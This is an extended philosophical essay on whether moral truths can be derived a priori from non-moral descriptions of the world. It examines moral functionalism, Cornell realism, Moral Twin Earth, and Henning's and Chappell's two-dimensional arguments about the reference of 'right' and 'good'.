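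This strategy works for any causal or social influence on reference that speakers would recognise as relevant. A speaker's reference-fixing condition includes whatever facts would lead her, if she were fully informed and perfectly rational, to say "so that is what an elm is". Boyd's theory could be a priori in this sense even though he reached it by studying the history of science, because he would have made explicit a condition that he and other speakers were already disposed to apply.

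When someone thinks about Hesperus (the evening star) and draws a conclusion about Hesperus, it seems obvious to her that she is still thinking about the same thing, and she needs no evidence for this. Schroeter and Schroeter propose that causal and historical links between thoughts help to make them uses of one concept, whereas Chalmers and Jackson would explain the sameness by a condition that she associates with both thoughts. On Schroeter and Schroeter's view, everyone who shares a non-indexical concept must use it to refer to the same thing, however much their other beliefs differ.

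If this is correct, Ida and Tom might share the concept of rightness through its common history even though they would apply it differently after ideal reflection. At least one of them would then be wrong about what is right and would not discover the mistake by reasoning from D1. Heck cites Laura Schroeter among the critics of frontloading itself. She holds that the move to a priori scrutability relies on a contested view about how people should answer questions like "What is water?", and that those who think meaning depends on the environment have good reason to reject it.

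Chalmers (2014), in *Front Loading and Fregean Sense*, replied to Schroeter and two other critics, Ram Neta and Jason Stanley. He could answer that D already includes the causal history of every concept. If the right way to answer "What is rightness?" depends on that history, the reasoner can take it into account. If the right method has to be discovered empirically, the evidence for it is also in D. At some point she has to assess evidence by rules she did not learn from evidence, and those rules would be a priori.

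This is a strong reply to the idea that knowledge of reference is entirely empirical. But very general rules of evidence might leave Ida and Tom's disagreement unresolved. Heck could also say that people are justified in using some rules because those rules happen to be reliable in our world, which would not make them a priori.

In *Review of David J. Chalmers’ Constructing the World*, Polger doubts that it matters much whether truths can be derived a priori from a description of the world. Physicists can turn an explanation into an a priori conditional by including the law of gravitation in the antecedent, but they found the law by experiment, and he does not see how the conditional would improve their understanding of the world. He is also unconvinced that verdicts about Gettier cases are a priori, though he admits he has no other account of them.

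Boyd could agree with Polger and say that all the substantive work in ethics is in discovering D. But the conditional matters more in ethics than in physics. Ida and Tom have already discovered D1 and still disagree about Ana. If "if D1, then Ana acted rightly" is a priori, they should be able to settle their dispute by reasoning alone. Otherwise, they need something besides the non-moral facts and good reasoning.

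Frontloading cannot settle whether moral truths can be derived a priori from a description of the world, because it only turns conditional knowledge that someone already has into a priori knowledge. It does not help if nobody is in a position to know "if D1, then being right is maximising welfare". The astronaut's refusal to change his mind about the bridge suggests that speakers do not accept such conditionals when causal regulation is all they have to go on. On Chalmers and Jackson's account of understanding, that refusal is evidence about the meaning of "right". Something other than causal regulation would then have to fix the word's reference, such as its role in the moral beliefs that speakers share, and the derivation would need a new first premise.

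## Can shared moral beliefs supply the condition that fixes reference?

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's moral functionalism makes sense of the astronaut's verdict about the man on the bridge. According to this theory, moral terms get their meaning from their roles in shared moral beliefs, one of which may be that it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save five others. If speakers know these roles by understanding the words, they know a priori what a property must be like to be rightness. This knowledge would give the derivation the new first premise it needs.

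### Folk morality

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) call the shared beliefs folk morality and divide them into three kinds of clauses. Input clauses lead from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, such as that killing is typically wrong and that inflicting suffering is bad. Internal role clauses connect moral terms with one another. For example, even people who deny that we must always do what is best probably agree that doing so is always permissible. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. People who believe they ought to stop eating meat, for example, tend to become vegetarians.

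Jackson and Pettit's simplest argument for the theory is that it explains how philosophers argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism object that it would allow us to punish the innocent, that it forbids us ever to do less than the best, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern an input clause, an internal role clause and an output clause, respectively. If utilitarians answered every such objection to everyone's satisfaction, Jackson and Pettit think the debate would be over, because utilitarians would have shown that their theory makes true the beliefs that give moral words their meaning.

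Boyd could explain the same practice differently. Chemists also test theories of acids against what they already believe about acids, but those beliefs may be evidence about acids without defining the word "acid". So the argument shows that shared moral beliefs matter in moral inquiry, but not that they fix what moral words mean.

### Defining "right" without moral words

Moral functionalists use a method that David Lewis developed from the work of Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap. It defines all the special terms of a theory at once. Imagine a folk morality with only two moral terms, "right" and "wrong":

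- **Input:** Rescuing people from danger is right, and being cruel for fun is wrong.
- **Internal role:** An act is wrong if and only if it is not right.
- **Output:** People tend to do what they believe is right and to avoid what they believe is wrong.

Joining these clauses into one sentence and replacing "right" with the variable *x* and "wrong" with *z* gives T(*x*, *z*): rescuing people from danger has *x*, and being cruel for fun has *z*; an act has *z* if and only if it lacks *x*; and people tend to do what they believe has *x* and to avoid what they believe has *z*.

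The Ramsey sentence for this folk morality is the claim that some pair of properties fits the description:

*There are properties x and z such that T(x, z).*

To define "right", add that the act in question has the first property of the pair:

*An act y is right if and only if there are properties x and z such that y has x and T(x, z).*

The definition of "wrong" is the same except that *y* has *z*. Neither definition is circular, because no moral word appears after "if and only if". "Right" and "wrong" still help to define each other through the clause that connects *x* with *z*.

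In both W1 and W2, Ana broke her promise to a dying friend and gave his money to a children's hospital. Suppose that people in W1 tend to do what they believe maximises welfare and ignore duties that conflict with it, while people in W2 do the opposite. In W1 the properties that satisfy T are maximising welfare and failing to maximise it. In W2 they are complying with certain duties and violating them. (Assume that no other pair satisfies T in either world.) The complete non-moral description D1 therefore implies that Ana's act has the first property of a pair that satisfies T and so, by the definition, that she acted rightly. If the definition is a priori, so is "if D1, then Ana acted rightly".

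The reasoner has to know what moves people in W1, but she does not have to interpret their moral talk. The definition also explains why two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way, which almost everyone accepts. If *x* is a property we can pick out in non-moral terms, two acts alike in every non-moral respect must both have it or both lack it.

The output clause raises a question about motivation, because someone could work out that an act has the property that plays the rightness role and not care. According to van Roojen's (1995) summary, Jackson and Pettit answer in their earlier paper, *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation*, that there are two ways to believe that an act is right. A person can grasp the definition and conclude that the act satisfies it, or she can be disposed to reason and act as the clauses describe, for instance by preferring options she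 regards as right. Only the second way guarantees some motivation.

### The role reading and the rigid reading

The definition allows different properties to play the rightness role in different worlds. On the role reading, an act in any world is right if it has whatever property plays the role *in that world*. On the rigid reading, "right" names the property that plays the role in the actual world, and it refers to that property in every counterfactual world as well. The two readings give different answers to the question whether Ana acted rightly:

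| | W1 as counterfactual | W2 as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| **Role reading, W1 as actual** | Yes | No |
| **Role reading, W2 as actual** | Yes | No |
| **Rigid reading, W1 as actual** | Yes | Yes |
| **Rigid reading, W2 as actual** | No | No |

The readings differ here only because the toy theory has an output clause and different properties move people in W1 and W2. If every clause picked out the same properties in all possible worlds, the readings would give the same result.

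On both readings, Ana acted rightly if W1 is actual and did not if W2 is actual. "Ana acted rightly" therefore has the same primary intension on both readings, and "if D1, then Ana acted rightly" is a priori. On the role reading, this conditional is also necessary. On the rigid reading, it is not necessary if W2 is actual, because "right" then refers to compliance with duties even when we describe W1. The conditional is then false in W1, where D1 is true but Ana breaks her promise.

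The rigid reading is closer to Cornell realism. If W1 is actual, "being right is maximising welfare" is a necessary truth that people can know only with the help of experience, like "water is H2O". The a priori claim is that an act is right if and only if it has the property that actually plays the role. In *Red, Bitter, Best*, Yablo notes that Jackson can accept such a posteriori identities and still disagree with Cornell realists about whether moral language has a non-moral analysis.

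On the role reading, being right is the higher-order property of having *some* property that plays the role, and the definition is both a priori and necessary. People learn from experience only that maximising welfare plays the role in their world. The role reading also makes "right" two-dimensionally symmetric, because what the word applies to in a given world does not depend on which world is considered as actual.

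### Mature folk morality

Unlike the toy theory, real folk morality contains contradictions. People's first reactions to different versions of the trolley case often conflict, for example, and no properties can satisfy a contradictory theory. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson therefore defined moral terms by their roles in *mature* folk morality, the theory that people will reach after debate and critical reflection, or would reach if they kept at it and did not die out too soon. Robinson's *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* quotes Jackson's statement that, on this definition, it is a priori that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays the rightness role in mature folk morality. Only experience can show which property that is.

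This gives Jackson an answer to Moore. The question "I see that this act keeps a promise, but is it right?" is open partly because the debate that will settle the role of "right" is unfinished. If the debate ended, a property fitted the role, and someone still found the question open, Jackson would insist that nothing remained to be asked.

An ideal reasoner would now have to work out from D how the debate would end. D may well contain enough information about people for this. But Yablo points out that morality could develop in ways we would regard as misguided, because future moralists might rely on bad analogies or give in to self-interest. Nobody who uses "right" today means to defer to whatever moral views people later come to hold. So the condition has to be about what people would conclude if they thought *carefully* and *reasonably*, with *due* concern for everyone.

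Yablo argues that Jackson cannot easily analyse evaluative words like "reasonable" in the way he analyses moral terms. "Reasonable" would refer to whatever property plays the reasonableness role in the theory we would reach by developing our ideas about reason in the most reasonable way. But to find that theory, we must already know which developments are reasonable. Hatzimoysis (2002) similarly objects in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* that if words like "fair" and "critical" have normative content, the analysis uses what it was supposed to explain.

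A functionalist could instead describe the right kind of debate in non-normative terms, as one in which everyone gets to speak, nobody makes threats and nobody holds false beliefs about non-moral facts. But speakers would have to be committed to letting this procedure settle what their moral words refer to, and Robinson doubts that they are committed to any definite procedure. He compares them to an author who admits in a preface that the book probably contains false claims. The author is open to correction but still asserts every claim in the book. Speakers may likewise admit that later debate could prove them wrong without letting it determine what their words mean.

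Suppose the nurse tells the astronaut that after centuries of debate his people agreed that it is right to push the man. He would probably take this more seriously than her news about causal regulation. But he would want to know what had persuaded them, and he would not change his mind if he learned that they had just grown tired of objecting. Mature folk morality is therefore a better candidate than causal regulation for what speakers are willing to defer to, but their deference depends on whether they judge the reasoning to be good, and a non-moral description might not settle whether it is.

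### If people never converge

Jackson hoped and believed that people would converge on a single mature folk morality. He thought that folk morality already included this expectation, because people would otherwise see no point in debating. Yablo replies that the *hope* of agreement is reason enough to debate. He adds that ordinary speakers are unlikely to have made the meaning of "right" depend on a prediction that may turn out false.

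Jackson accepted that rightness would be relative to a moral community if different groups would converge on different theories. Robinson explains why this would be a problem even now. If each of us already belongs to one of these possible communities, some of our moral arguments are real disagreements and others are misunderstandings, and nobody can tell which are which. If we do not yet belong to any of them, our moral words are indeterminate on many of the questions we argue about most. Ida and Tom, who knew all the non-moral facts and disagreed about Ana, would either each be correct about a different property or have no fact to disagree about.

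In 2023 Jackson and Pettit were still optimistic, but they accepted that some apparent moral disagreements may be merely verbal. They added that every theory of moral language must allow for this, because it is an empirical question whether two people, or speakers of English and Croatian, mean the same thing by their words. That is true, but moral functionalism makes sameness of meaning depend on how far people's moral theories agree, so it predicts misunderstanding where moral disagreement is deepest.

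### Theories that fit several sets of properties

This kind of definition works only if exactly one set of properties satisfies folk morality, and possibly none does. Someone might insist that believing an act is right always brings a desire to do it, and argue that no property acts really have meets this condition. If that were correct, nothing would be right. Jackson and Pettit would rather relax a clause of folk morality than accept this conclusion, much as physicists kept talking about atoms after discovering that atoms could be split.

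Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, argues that this remedy has a drawback. If folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that some properties satisfy it, it may be so weak that several sets of properties do. In the toy theory, this would happen in a third world, W3, where beliefs about welfare and beliefs about duty both tend to move people. Both pairs of properties satisfy T there. Ana's act maximises welfare, so by the definition it is right. But it also violates a duty, so by the matching definition it is wrong. This contradicts the internal role clause, on which no act is both. If we add that the pair must be unique, as the 1995 version of moral functionalism did, the contradiction disappears, but then no act in W3 is right or wrong.

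Functionalists could add more clauses until only one pair is left. For example, "It is wrong to break a promise to the dead even to help sick children" would exclude the welfare pair. But utilitarians who reject that clause would then be denying something that follows from the meaning of "wrong". Hatzimoysis argues that functionalists who want to avoid this can include only what all moral systems share, which may be little more than trivia such as "a virtuous person does what is right". Such a clause rules out almost nothing. If we replace "virtuous" and "right" with variables, punctuality and being on time satisfy it, because punctual people do things on time.

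Van Roojen points out that the danger also depends on which words we replace. If "reasonable" and "reason" count as evaluative and we replace them with variables too, fewer terms stay fixed and there are more ways to satisfy the theory. If we leave them in place, the definition may still contain evaluative terms.

Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat* gives a version of the theory that helps with both problems. In this version, a moral term refers to the "best deserver" of its role, the property that comes closest to playing the role, provided it comes close enough. Some clauses of folk morality can then be false. A utilitarian can reject the clause about promises to the dead without misusing the word "wrong", since she may think the best deserver fits the other clauses but not this one. Functionalists can therefore include many clauses without excluding rival moral theories, and a long, detailed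 theory is less likely to fit two sets of properties equally well.

But it is unclear how to measure which property comes closest. The best deserver may be maximising welfare if clauses about suffering count for more than clauses about promises, or compliance with duties if they count for less. The a priori route requires speakers to know the weights implicitly, by understanding the words. Ida and Tom would probably weight the clauses differently, and it is hard to see how their shared understanding of "right" would show that either was mistaken.

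### Two peoples with different folk moralities

In 2009 Horgan and Timmons adapted Moral Twin Earth to moral functionalism. They granted that all human beings share one folk morality and imagined a planet whose inhabitants share a slightly different one but use moral words to guide their lives much as we do.

Suppose an Earthling says that giving to charity is obligatory and a visitor from the other planet says that it is not. If the two roles are different enough, the speakers use "obligatory" to refer to different properties, and both statements can be true, even though the speakers seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons also repeated their charge of chauvinism: if moral functionalism were true, people with a different folk morality could not even have the concept of obligation.

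Elliott and Isserow defend analytic naturalism against both charges. They doubt that the two speakers in the example can refer to different properties and still disagree. The more alike the two folk moralities are, the more likely it is that one property best fits both roles, but as they diverge, it becomes less obvious that the speakers disagree. For example, if people on another planet called an act "obligatory" when it burns fat and builds muscle, they would be talking about exercise rather than morality.

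Even if the two words refer to different properties, Elliott and Isserow think the speakers probably really disagree, because people can disagree without contradicting each other. Suppose a match will start when it next rains. One player sees storm clouds in the east and says, "The match will begin soon." The other replies, "The wind is blowing from the west." Both remarks may be true, since there may be clouds in the west that neither player has seen. But the players still disagree about whether the match will start soon.

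Similarly, the Earthling believes that obligations give people especially weighty reasons that have nothing to do with self-interest, and she concludes that there are such reasons to give to charity. The visitor believes the same about whatever his own word refers to, and concludes that there are no such reasons to give to charity. They disagree about what reasons people have. They can do so even if they share no moral concepts, because someone could have the concept of a reason without having any concept of morality.

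Horgan and Timmons could respond that words like "reason" also get their meaning from a folk theory, and that the two peoples' theories of reasons may differ too. Elliott and Isserow answer that the same argument applies to the theories of reasons. If both theories connect reasons with behaviour, motivation and other non-normative matters in similar ways, but apply the word "reason" to different things, they probably have incompatible implications for the non-normative world, in which case at most one of them can be entirely true.

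This account is convincing for ordinary disputes, in which both sides are ignorant of a great deal. It works less well for ideal reasoners. Suppose the Earthling and the visitor both know every non-normative truth. They no longer disagree about behaviour or motivation, so if "reason" means different things to them, there may be nothing left for them to disagree about. If it means the same, they can still disagree about whether there are weighty reasons to give to charity, but then something other than their different folk theories has to determine what "reason" refers to. In either case, what each of them says about obligation may be true. Elliott and Isserow set out to show only that the dispute is probably more than verbal, and they succeed, but they do not provide the single fact about obligation that most realists want.

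Their answer to the second charge is stronger. On the functionalist account, understanding "obligatory" means understanding how a set of properties would have to be related to one another and to the non-moral world. Anyone who can do this for one folk morality can do it for others by changing the relations. A reader of the toy theory can easily understand a variant in which rescuing people from danger is wrong. Without this ability, nobody could consider whether their own community's morality was mistaken.

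### What a Cornell realist would have to give up

Jackson and the Cornell realists largely agree about what moral properties are. Brandom (2006), in *Jackson—Week 6*, sets out Jackson's argument that every ethical predicate has a non-moral equivalent. The argument starts with an ethical sentence and the complete non-moral description of each possible world where it is true. Since worlds that are alike in non-moral respects are alike morally, the sentence is true at exactly those worlds where one of the descriptions is true. By the same reasoning, for every ethical predicate there is a non-moral predicate, perhaps infinitely long, that applies to the same things in every world. Williamson objects that this follows only from stronger and more doubtful claims about how the moral depends on the non-moral than the one Jackson relies on. Even if the argument succeeds, Jackson needs moral functionalism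 to show that speakers can find the equivalent predicate by reflecting on a moral word.

A Cornell realist who accepts moral functionalism on the role reading becomes an analytic naturalist, because the definition then states in non-moral terms what it is to be right. On the rigid reading, she can remain a synthetic naturalist about the nature of rightness, because experience is still necessary to discover that rightness is, say, Boyd's cluster of human goods or the property of promoting it. The definition also leaves open whether the property that plays the role is natural in the sense of belonging to a scientific account of the world, as Jackson and Pettit acknowledge. But she is no longer a synthetic naturalist about the word "right", because she has accepted that anyone who understands it can know a priori which non-moral condition fixes its reference. That would be a significant conceptual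 truth, and Boyd doubted that there are any.

She could avoid this concession by treating the role itself as an empirical discovery. *The revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (Stamatiadis-Bréhier 2023) examines a reply of this kind to Horgan and Timmons's original argument. People can meet their nutritional needs with a diet of potatoes, maize and game, or with one of rice, fish and greens. Perhaps a consequentialist moral code and a deontological one can likewise both satisfy the human needs Boyd had in mind. The moral words on both planets would then refer to one higher-order property, the satisfaction of those needs, which could still have effects through the different properties that realise it.

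Stamatiadis-Bréhier objects that both codes might satisfy the needs perfectly. The two peoples would then go on applying their moral words differently even under ideal conditions, and the property they both referred to would not settle whether Ana acted rightly. He argues that realists must either accept controversial conclusions about morality or make substantial assumptions to rule out such a tie. A Cornell realist who takes this route remains a synthetic naturalist. But the claim that "right" refers to the satisfaction of needs is then empirical, so an ideal reasoner cannot use it as an a priori premise.

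## Should what is right depend on which world is actual?

If "right" is rigid, it refers to the same property in every counterfactual world, but people may still need experience to find out which property that is. Tim Henning used this combination to defend moral realism in *Moral Realism and Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2011). Richard Yetter Chappell thinks no theory of this kind can be true of moral words. In his view, if we already know everything about an act and its circumstances, learning which world is actual should not change our verdict on the act.

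### Attitudes that fix reference

Henning begins with how we translate moral words. Suppose foreigners approve of the things they call "glim" and try to bring them about. We are inclined to translate "glim" as "good" even if they apply it to different things than we call "good", because their attitudes matter more to the translation than whether the two words apply to the same things. Henning takes this to show that practical attitudes such as approval fix what moral words refer to.

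On his theory, "good" refers, in a world considered as actual, to whatever property our relevant attitudes turn out to favour if that world is the real one. It then refers to the same property in every counterfactual world, whatever people there approve of. Suppose that what we actually disapprove of, when we call acts wrong, is causing pointless suffering. Compare two claims:

- If nobody had minded pointless suffering, kicking dogs would still have been wrong.
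- If it turns out that nobody minds pointless suffering, and nobody ever has, then kicking dogs is not wrong.

On Henning's semantics, the claim about what would have been the case is true, because we judge the imagined world by the property that we actually disapprove of. Realists want this verdict, and a simple subjectivist, for whom "wrong" just means "disapproved of", cannot give it. Henning can therefore say that goodness is an objective property whose nature and existence do not depend on anyone's attitudes. But on his semantics the claim about how things may turn out is also true, unless people turn out to disapprove of kicking dogs for some other reason.

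Davies and Humberstone (1980), in *Two notions of necessity*, had already suggested that moral words might work this way. They proposed that when we apply moral words to a counterfactual situation, we look for the non-moral qualities that actually arouse our disapproval, even if those qualities would arouse different feelings, or none, in that situation. But they were defending subjectivism, so rigidity alone does not make a theory realist. A subjectivist could concede that "wrong" and "disapproved of" behave differently in counterfactual claims and still hold that moral vocabulary adds nothing to what we can assert.

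Chappell pressed this point against Henning in *Moral Judgments, 2Dism, and Attitudinal Commitments* (2011). Realists who deny that being good consists in being approved of will also want to deny that approval determines what "good" refers to. The abstract of his *The 2-D Argument Against Metaethical Naturalism* says that rigidification hides the realist's worry rather than resolving it.

Chappell's example is a community that steadily pursues pain and suffering for their own sake. Henning allows that "good" may turn out not to apply to the things a community favours, since people who care about relieving suffering may favour a medicine that makes it worse. But Chappell thinks that if *our* community turned out to be the one that pursues suffering, and full information and a vivid imagination would not change its mind, we should conclude that it is plain wrong. Henning's theory doesn't allow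 that conclusion.

Chappell offers another explanation of how we translate "glim". If something is good, it is desirable, so anyone who calls a thing good is committed to desiring it. Foreigners who called things good but never wanted them would be incoherent, and a charitable translator avoids interpreting people that way. This explanation fits the evidence as well as Henning's does, without requiring attitudes to fix reference.

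### Blackburn's supervenience argument

Henning also offers his semantics as an answer to an argument about supervenience. R. M. Hare observed in 1952 that nobody can sensibly say that two paintings are exactly alike except that one is good and the other is not, since some other difference must make one of them good. Franzén, in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*, explains how Hare and Simon Blackburn turned this observation against realism. Reflection on the word "good" shows that if one man with exactly St Francis's non-moral qualities is good, any other such man in the same world is good too, but it does not show that such a man must be good. Blackburn thought that realists could not explain why we can rule out a world where some of these men are good and others are not, when we cannot rule out a world where all of them are good or one where none are.

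The two-dimensional table provides an explanation. In each row, "good" refers to a single natural property, which two men with exactly the same natural qualities must either share or lack. Since this is so in every row, we can know it a priori. But the rows differ over which property it is, so reflection alone does not tell us whether men like St Francis are good. (A complete description of the world would tell us, because it would include the attitudes that fix the reference of "good".)

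Franzén reports a common complaint that Hare and Blackburn understated what needs explaining. As James Dreier points out, it is not enough that nobody who is just like St Francis fails to be good. There *could not have been* such a person. In symbols, where *F* is any moral property and *G* some non-moral one:

*Strong supervenience:* □∀F∀x(Fx → ∃G(Gx ∧ □∀y(Gy → Fy)))

Strong supervenience is the thesis that, necessarily, anything with a moral property has some non-moral property that necessarily brings the moral one with it. Weak supervenience, which Hare and Blackburn discussed, omits the second "necessarily", so it would allow maximising happiness to make acts right in our world and keeping to duties to make them right in another. Henning's semantics yields strong supervenience because each row is constant.

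This is an advantage over simple subjectivism, but it does not depend on attitudes, since Boyd could give the same explanation using causal regulation instead. Expressivists can also explain strong supervenience. Blackburn treats "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong" as a moral claim, and an obviously bad one. Franzén develops Blackburn's idea by comparing our actual attitudes to a pair of glasses. We look at other possible worlds through them, so two people who are alike in every non-moral respect will look morally alike to us, whichever worlds they are in.

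### The oracle

Chappell first set out his symmetry argument in *Against Synthetic Ethical Naturalism* (2006). If *f*(*v*, *w*) is what a term picks out in world *w* when *v* is actual, the term is two-dimensionally symmetric if and only if, for all worlds *v*, *v′* and *w*,

*f*(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v′*, *w*).

Let *v* be the real world, @, and let *v′* be *w* itself. Then *f*(@, *w*) = *f*(*w*, *w*), so the secondary and primary intensions of a symmetric term coincide. The argument is short:

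1. If some identity of the form "being right is N" is a posteriori, then the two intensions of "right" differ.
2. The two intensions of "right" do not differ.
3. So no identity of this form is a posteriori.

Premise 1 holds for the same reason as with "water" and "H2O". If the identity is a posteriori, "right" and "N" have the same secondary intension but different primary intensions. When "N" is a description like "maximising welfare", which picks out the same property whichever world is actual, the property that "right" picks out must depend on which world is actual. A naturalist might choose a term for N whose reference also varies, but she could then restate the identity using a term whose reference does not vary, and the argument would apply to the restated identity.

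For premise 2, Chappell relies on a thought experiment from *The Parochialism of Metaethical Naturalism* (2021). Suppose an oracle tells us that we have always lived on Twin Earth and that the liquid in our lakes has never been H2O. We would take back our earlier judgement that Twin Earth has no water. This would be reasonable, because "water" is a word for the stuff we find around here. Chappell thinks moral judgements should not be parochial in this way.

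In the W1/W2 table, Ana's gift to the hospital is right in both worlds if W1 is actual and in neither if W2 is. Suppose Ida believes that she lives in W1 and judges that Ana acts rightly there. An oracle then tells her that she lives in W2. If the table is correct, Ida must now conclude that Ana does not act rightly in W1, and she must change her mind again if the oracle retracts the claim. Yet she has learned nothing new about what Ana does in W1, whom it helps or what she promised, because D1 already included all of that.

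Sinhababu's astronaut was in a similar position when the nurse told him what regulates his people's use of "right". His refusal to change his verdict counted against the causal regulation account of reference. Chappell's argument is more general, because it applies to any reference-fixing condition that different properties meet in different worlds, whether the condition involves causes, attitudes or the outcome of a long debate.

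Chappell compares Ida to someone who is asked whether a hypothetical act is wrong and first wants to know, "But is the agent in question me?" This comparison is not entirely fair to the naturalist, because that person is ready to judge herself by a different standard from everyone else, whereas Ida applies a single standard to every world, including her own. Ida should instead be troubled that her standard changes with news that seems irrelevant to Ana. The case against the table therefore depends on the news being irrelevant, which naturalists can question.

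### Accepting that morality depends on human psychology

Chappell objects to making what is right depend on the psychology of the people who judge an act, who may live in a different world from the one in which it is done. Everyone can agree that the psychology of the people an act affects sometimes makes a moral difference. If the children in the hospital had felt no pain and enjoyed being ill, Ana might have done better to build the monument. These facts about the children would be part of a complete description of the world in which she acts, so this kind of dependence doesn't breach symmetry. Boyd can likewise make goodness depend on what people need, as long as they are the people an act affects.

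Angra, a commenter on the 2021 post, defends this kind of dependence. Angra supposes that human beings share a mental system that produces moral disapproval when it receives certain information. If an oracle told us that, however much people learned, the shared system would condemn someone on an ordinary British income for buying meat because she likes it, we should be more confident that her choice is wrong than if the oracle told us the opposite. Angra concludes that morality is specific to our species. Intelligent aliens would probably have their own counterpart, and would be referring to that when they used the words we might translate as "morally wrong".

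Chappell answers that he has no reason to check his own moral sense against a species standard. But even if we share the reaction to the case, it may not show what Angra thinks it does. Angra points out that one should lose confidence in a theorem if a good mathematician reports an error in the proof, and Chappell agrees that testimony can count for or against something knowable a priori. What well-informed human beings would say about eating meat might be evidence of the same sort. The primary intension excludes such evidence because it represents what a logically omniscient reasoner would conclude. Even if all the experts on Twin Earth insisted that the lakes were full of H2O, this reasoner, taking Twin Earth as actual, would still conclude that water is XYZ.

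A clearer test is a case where people's agreement is no evidence at all. In the comments on a post with the same title as his paper, *The 2-D Argument Against Metaethical Naturalism* (2016), Chappell mentions a society that broadly approves of sadistic cruelty to animals. He thinks the cruelty would still be wrong if we turned out to be that society. Angra agrees that a whole society could be mistaken about this, but is not sure we can imagine our own world turning out to be one where people would *remain* mistaken after ideally rational reflection.

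Some philosophers would still accept that what is right depends on which world is actual. According to Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, the values are exactly the things that we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. He lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions that this definition raises. Suppose "we" are whoever our community turns out to consist of. If we turn out to be sadists whom ideal conditions would not cure, then cruelty is a value. Someone who already thinks that values come from the psychology of those who hold them can accept this. A realist would find it much harder to accept. She can say that cruelty would have been wrong even if we had all approved of it, but she also has to say that if it turns out that we do all approve of it, and always would, then it isn't wrong.

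### What the role reading costs

On the role reading of moral functionalism, Ida can ignore the oracle, because the rightness of Ana's act depends on which property plays the rightness role in the world where she acts. Chappell himself favoured something like this in 2006. He wrote that a thing that satisfies the "good-making role" in a world is good there, even if its underlying properties differ from those that play the role in our world.

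But in the toy version of folk morality, the property that plays the role depends on what people are moved to do. Ana acts rightly in W1 but not in W2, although she does the same thing with the same results in both. If the people around her had cared about duties instead of welfare, her act would not have been right. This is very close to saying that kicking dogs would be fine if nobody disapproved of it, which, as Franzén notes, nearly everyone rejects. Henning made moral terms rigid to avoid such claims.

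| | Does the verdict on Ana depend on which world is actual? | Does it depend on what moves people in the world where she acts? |
|---|---|---|
| **Rigid reading** | Yes | No |
| **Role reading** | No | Yes |

Realists who share both Chappell's intuition about the oracle and Henning's about attitudes want to answer "no" to both questions. They can do so only if the verdict on Ana is the same in all four cells of the W1/W2 table. But W1 and W2 were set up to differ in what regulates the word "right" and in what people care about. If the verdict never varies between them, neither difference affects what "right" refers to, and in at least one of these worlds such facts cannot explain what moral words refer to.

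A naturalist could instead choose a role such as satisfying the needs of everyone an act affects. Rightness would then vary only with people's needs, as most of us think it should, and not with what bystanders approve of or which world is actual. But such a role settles much more about which acts are right than the toy theory does, and Tom, who cares most about promises, will not accept that anyone who understands the word "right" is committed to it.

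### One property in every world

Some of the amended causal theories could also keep the referent constant. If one property is so elite that "right" refers to it however people use the word, then the word refers to it in both W1 and W2. On David Lewis's own measure of eliteness, the referent might still vary, because which properties are elite would depend on what turns out to be physically fundamental. Sayre-McCord requires the referent to be normatively significant. If normative significance does not depend on which world is actual, his condition may select the same property whenever people are responding to that property at all.

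A naturalist who takes this course has to give up the claim that the identity is a posteriori. If "right" picks out N in every world considered as actual, then "being right is N" has a primary intension that is true in every world, so according to Chalmers it is a priori. Chappell was happy with this result in 2006, and concluded that a naturalist realist should be an *analytic* naturalist and that the remaining task was to find the analysis.

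By 2016 Chappell thought the task was hopeless. His new argument concerns cognitive significance, which is roughly what a term conveys to someone who understands it. "Water is H2O" is informative because the two terms have different primary intensions. "Water is the watery stuff" is uninformative because "water" and "the watery stuff" (the liquid with the familiar role) have the same primary intension. Chappell infers that terms with the same primary intension have at least roughly the same cognitive significance. If "good" picked out happiness in every world, whether considered as actual or as counterfactual, "good" would then mean roughly the same as "happiness", and he thinks their meanings are not even close. He expects the same problem for any other naturalistic candidate. Unlike the argument from symmetry, this one also applies to analytic naturalists.

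Angra objected with an example from mathematics. Ordinals are numbers that extend the order of counting into the infinite. The first ordinal whose predecessors can be paired off one-to-one with the real numbers is also the first whose predecessors can be paired off with the sets of natural numbers. The two descriptions pick out the same ordinal in every possible world, yet they seem to differ in meaning, and it takes a proof to show that they pick out the same ordinal. Chappell replied that each description picks out a mathematical property, and that one ordinal turns out to have both. Similarly, he holds that "good" picks out goodness, and that we need moral insight to find out which things have it.

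This reply weakens his argument by showing that two terms can apply to the same things in every world considered as actual and still differ in cognitive significance. So a naturalist could hold that "right" applies in every world to exactly the acts that maximise welfare, even though "right" and "maximises welfare" differ in meaning. She would have to explain the difference without introducing a second, non-natural property. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell (2013), in *Mind-body meets metaethics*, discuss a "moral concept strategy" for naturalists, modelled on one way physicalists defend the identity of experiences with physical states. On this strategy, moral and natural concepts can be two quite different ways of thinking about one property. Chappell answered the mathematical case by saying that naturalists would need examples from outside mathematics, because familiar scientific reductions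 do not work like this. That is a reason for doubt, but naturalists may reply that moral concepts differ from scientific ones anyway.

Angra's other comparison was with colour. Nobody has a complete account of redness in other terms, but we do not conclude that redness is non-natural. Chappell accepts that such an account would be complicated. Redness might be a disposition to cause certain sensations in worlds like ours, and something else in worlds where particles have colours of their own. But he thinks we can see how the account could be completed without leaving anything out, whereas an account of goodness in terms of happiness or approval does not even look like a start. He adds that an "is" could never mean the same as an "ought", however complicated the "is" may be.

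That last claim is Moore's intuition again. Most readers will find it compelling, but Michael Smith's objection that a correct analysis need not be obvious still applies. Two-dimensional semantics makes the intuition's target more exact, because a naturalist can no longer avoid the intuition by comparing "good" with "water", but it adds little evidence that the intuition is correct.

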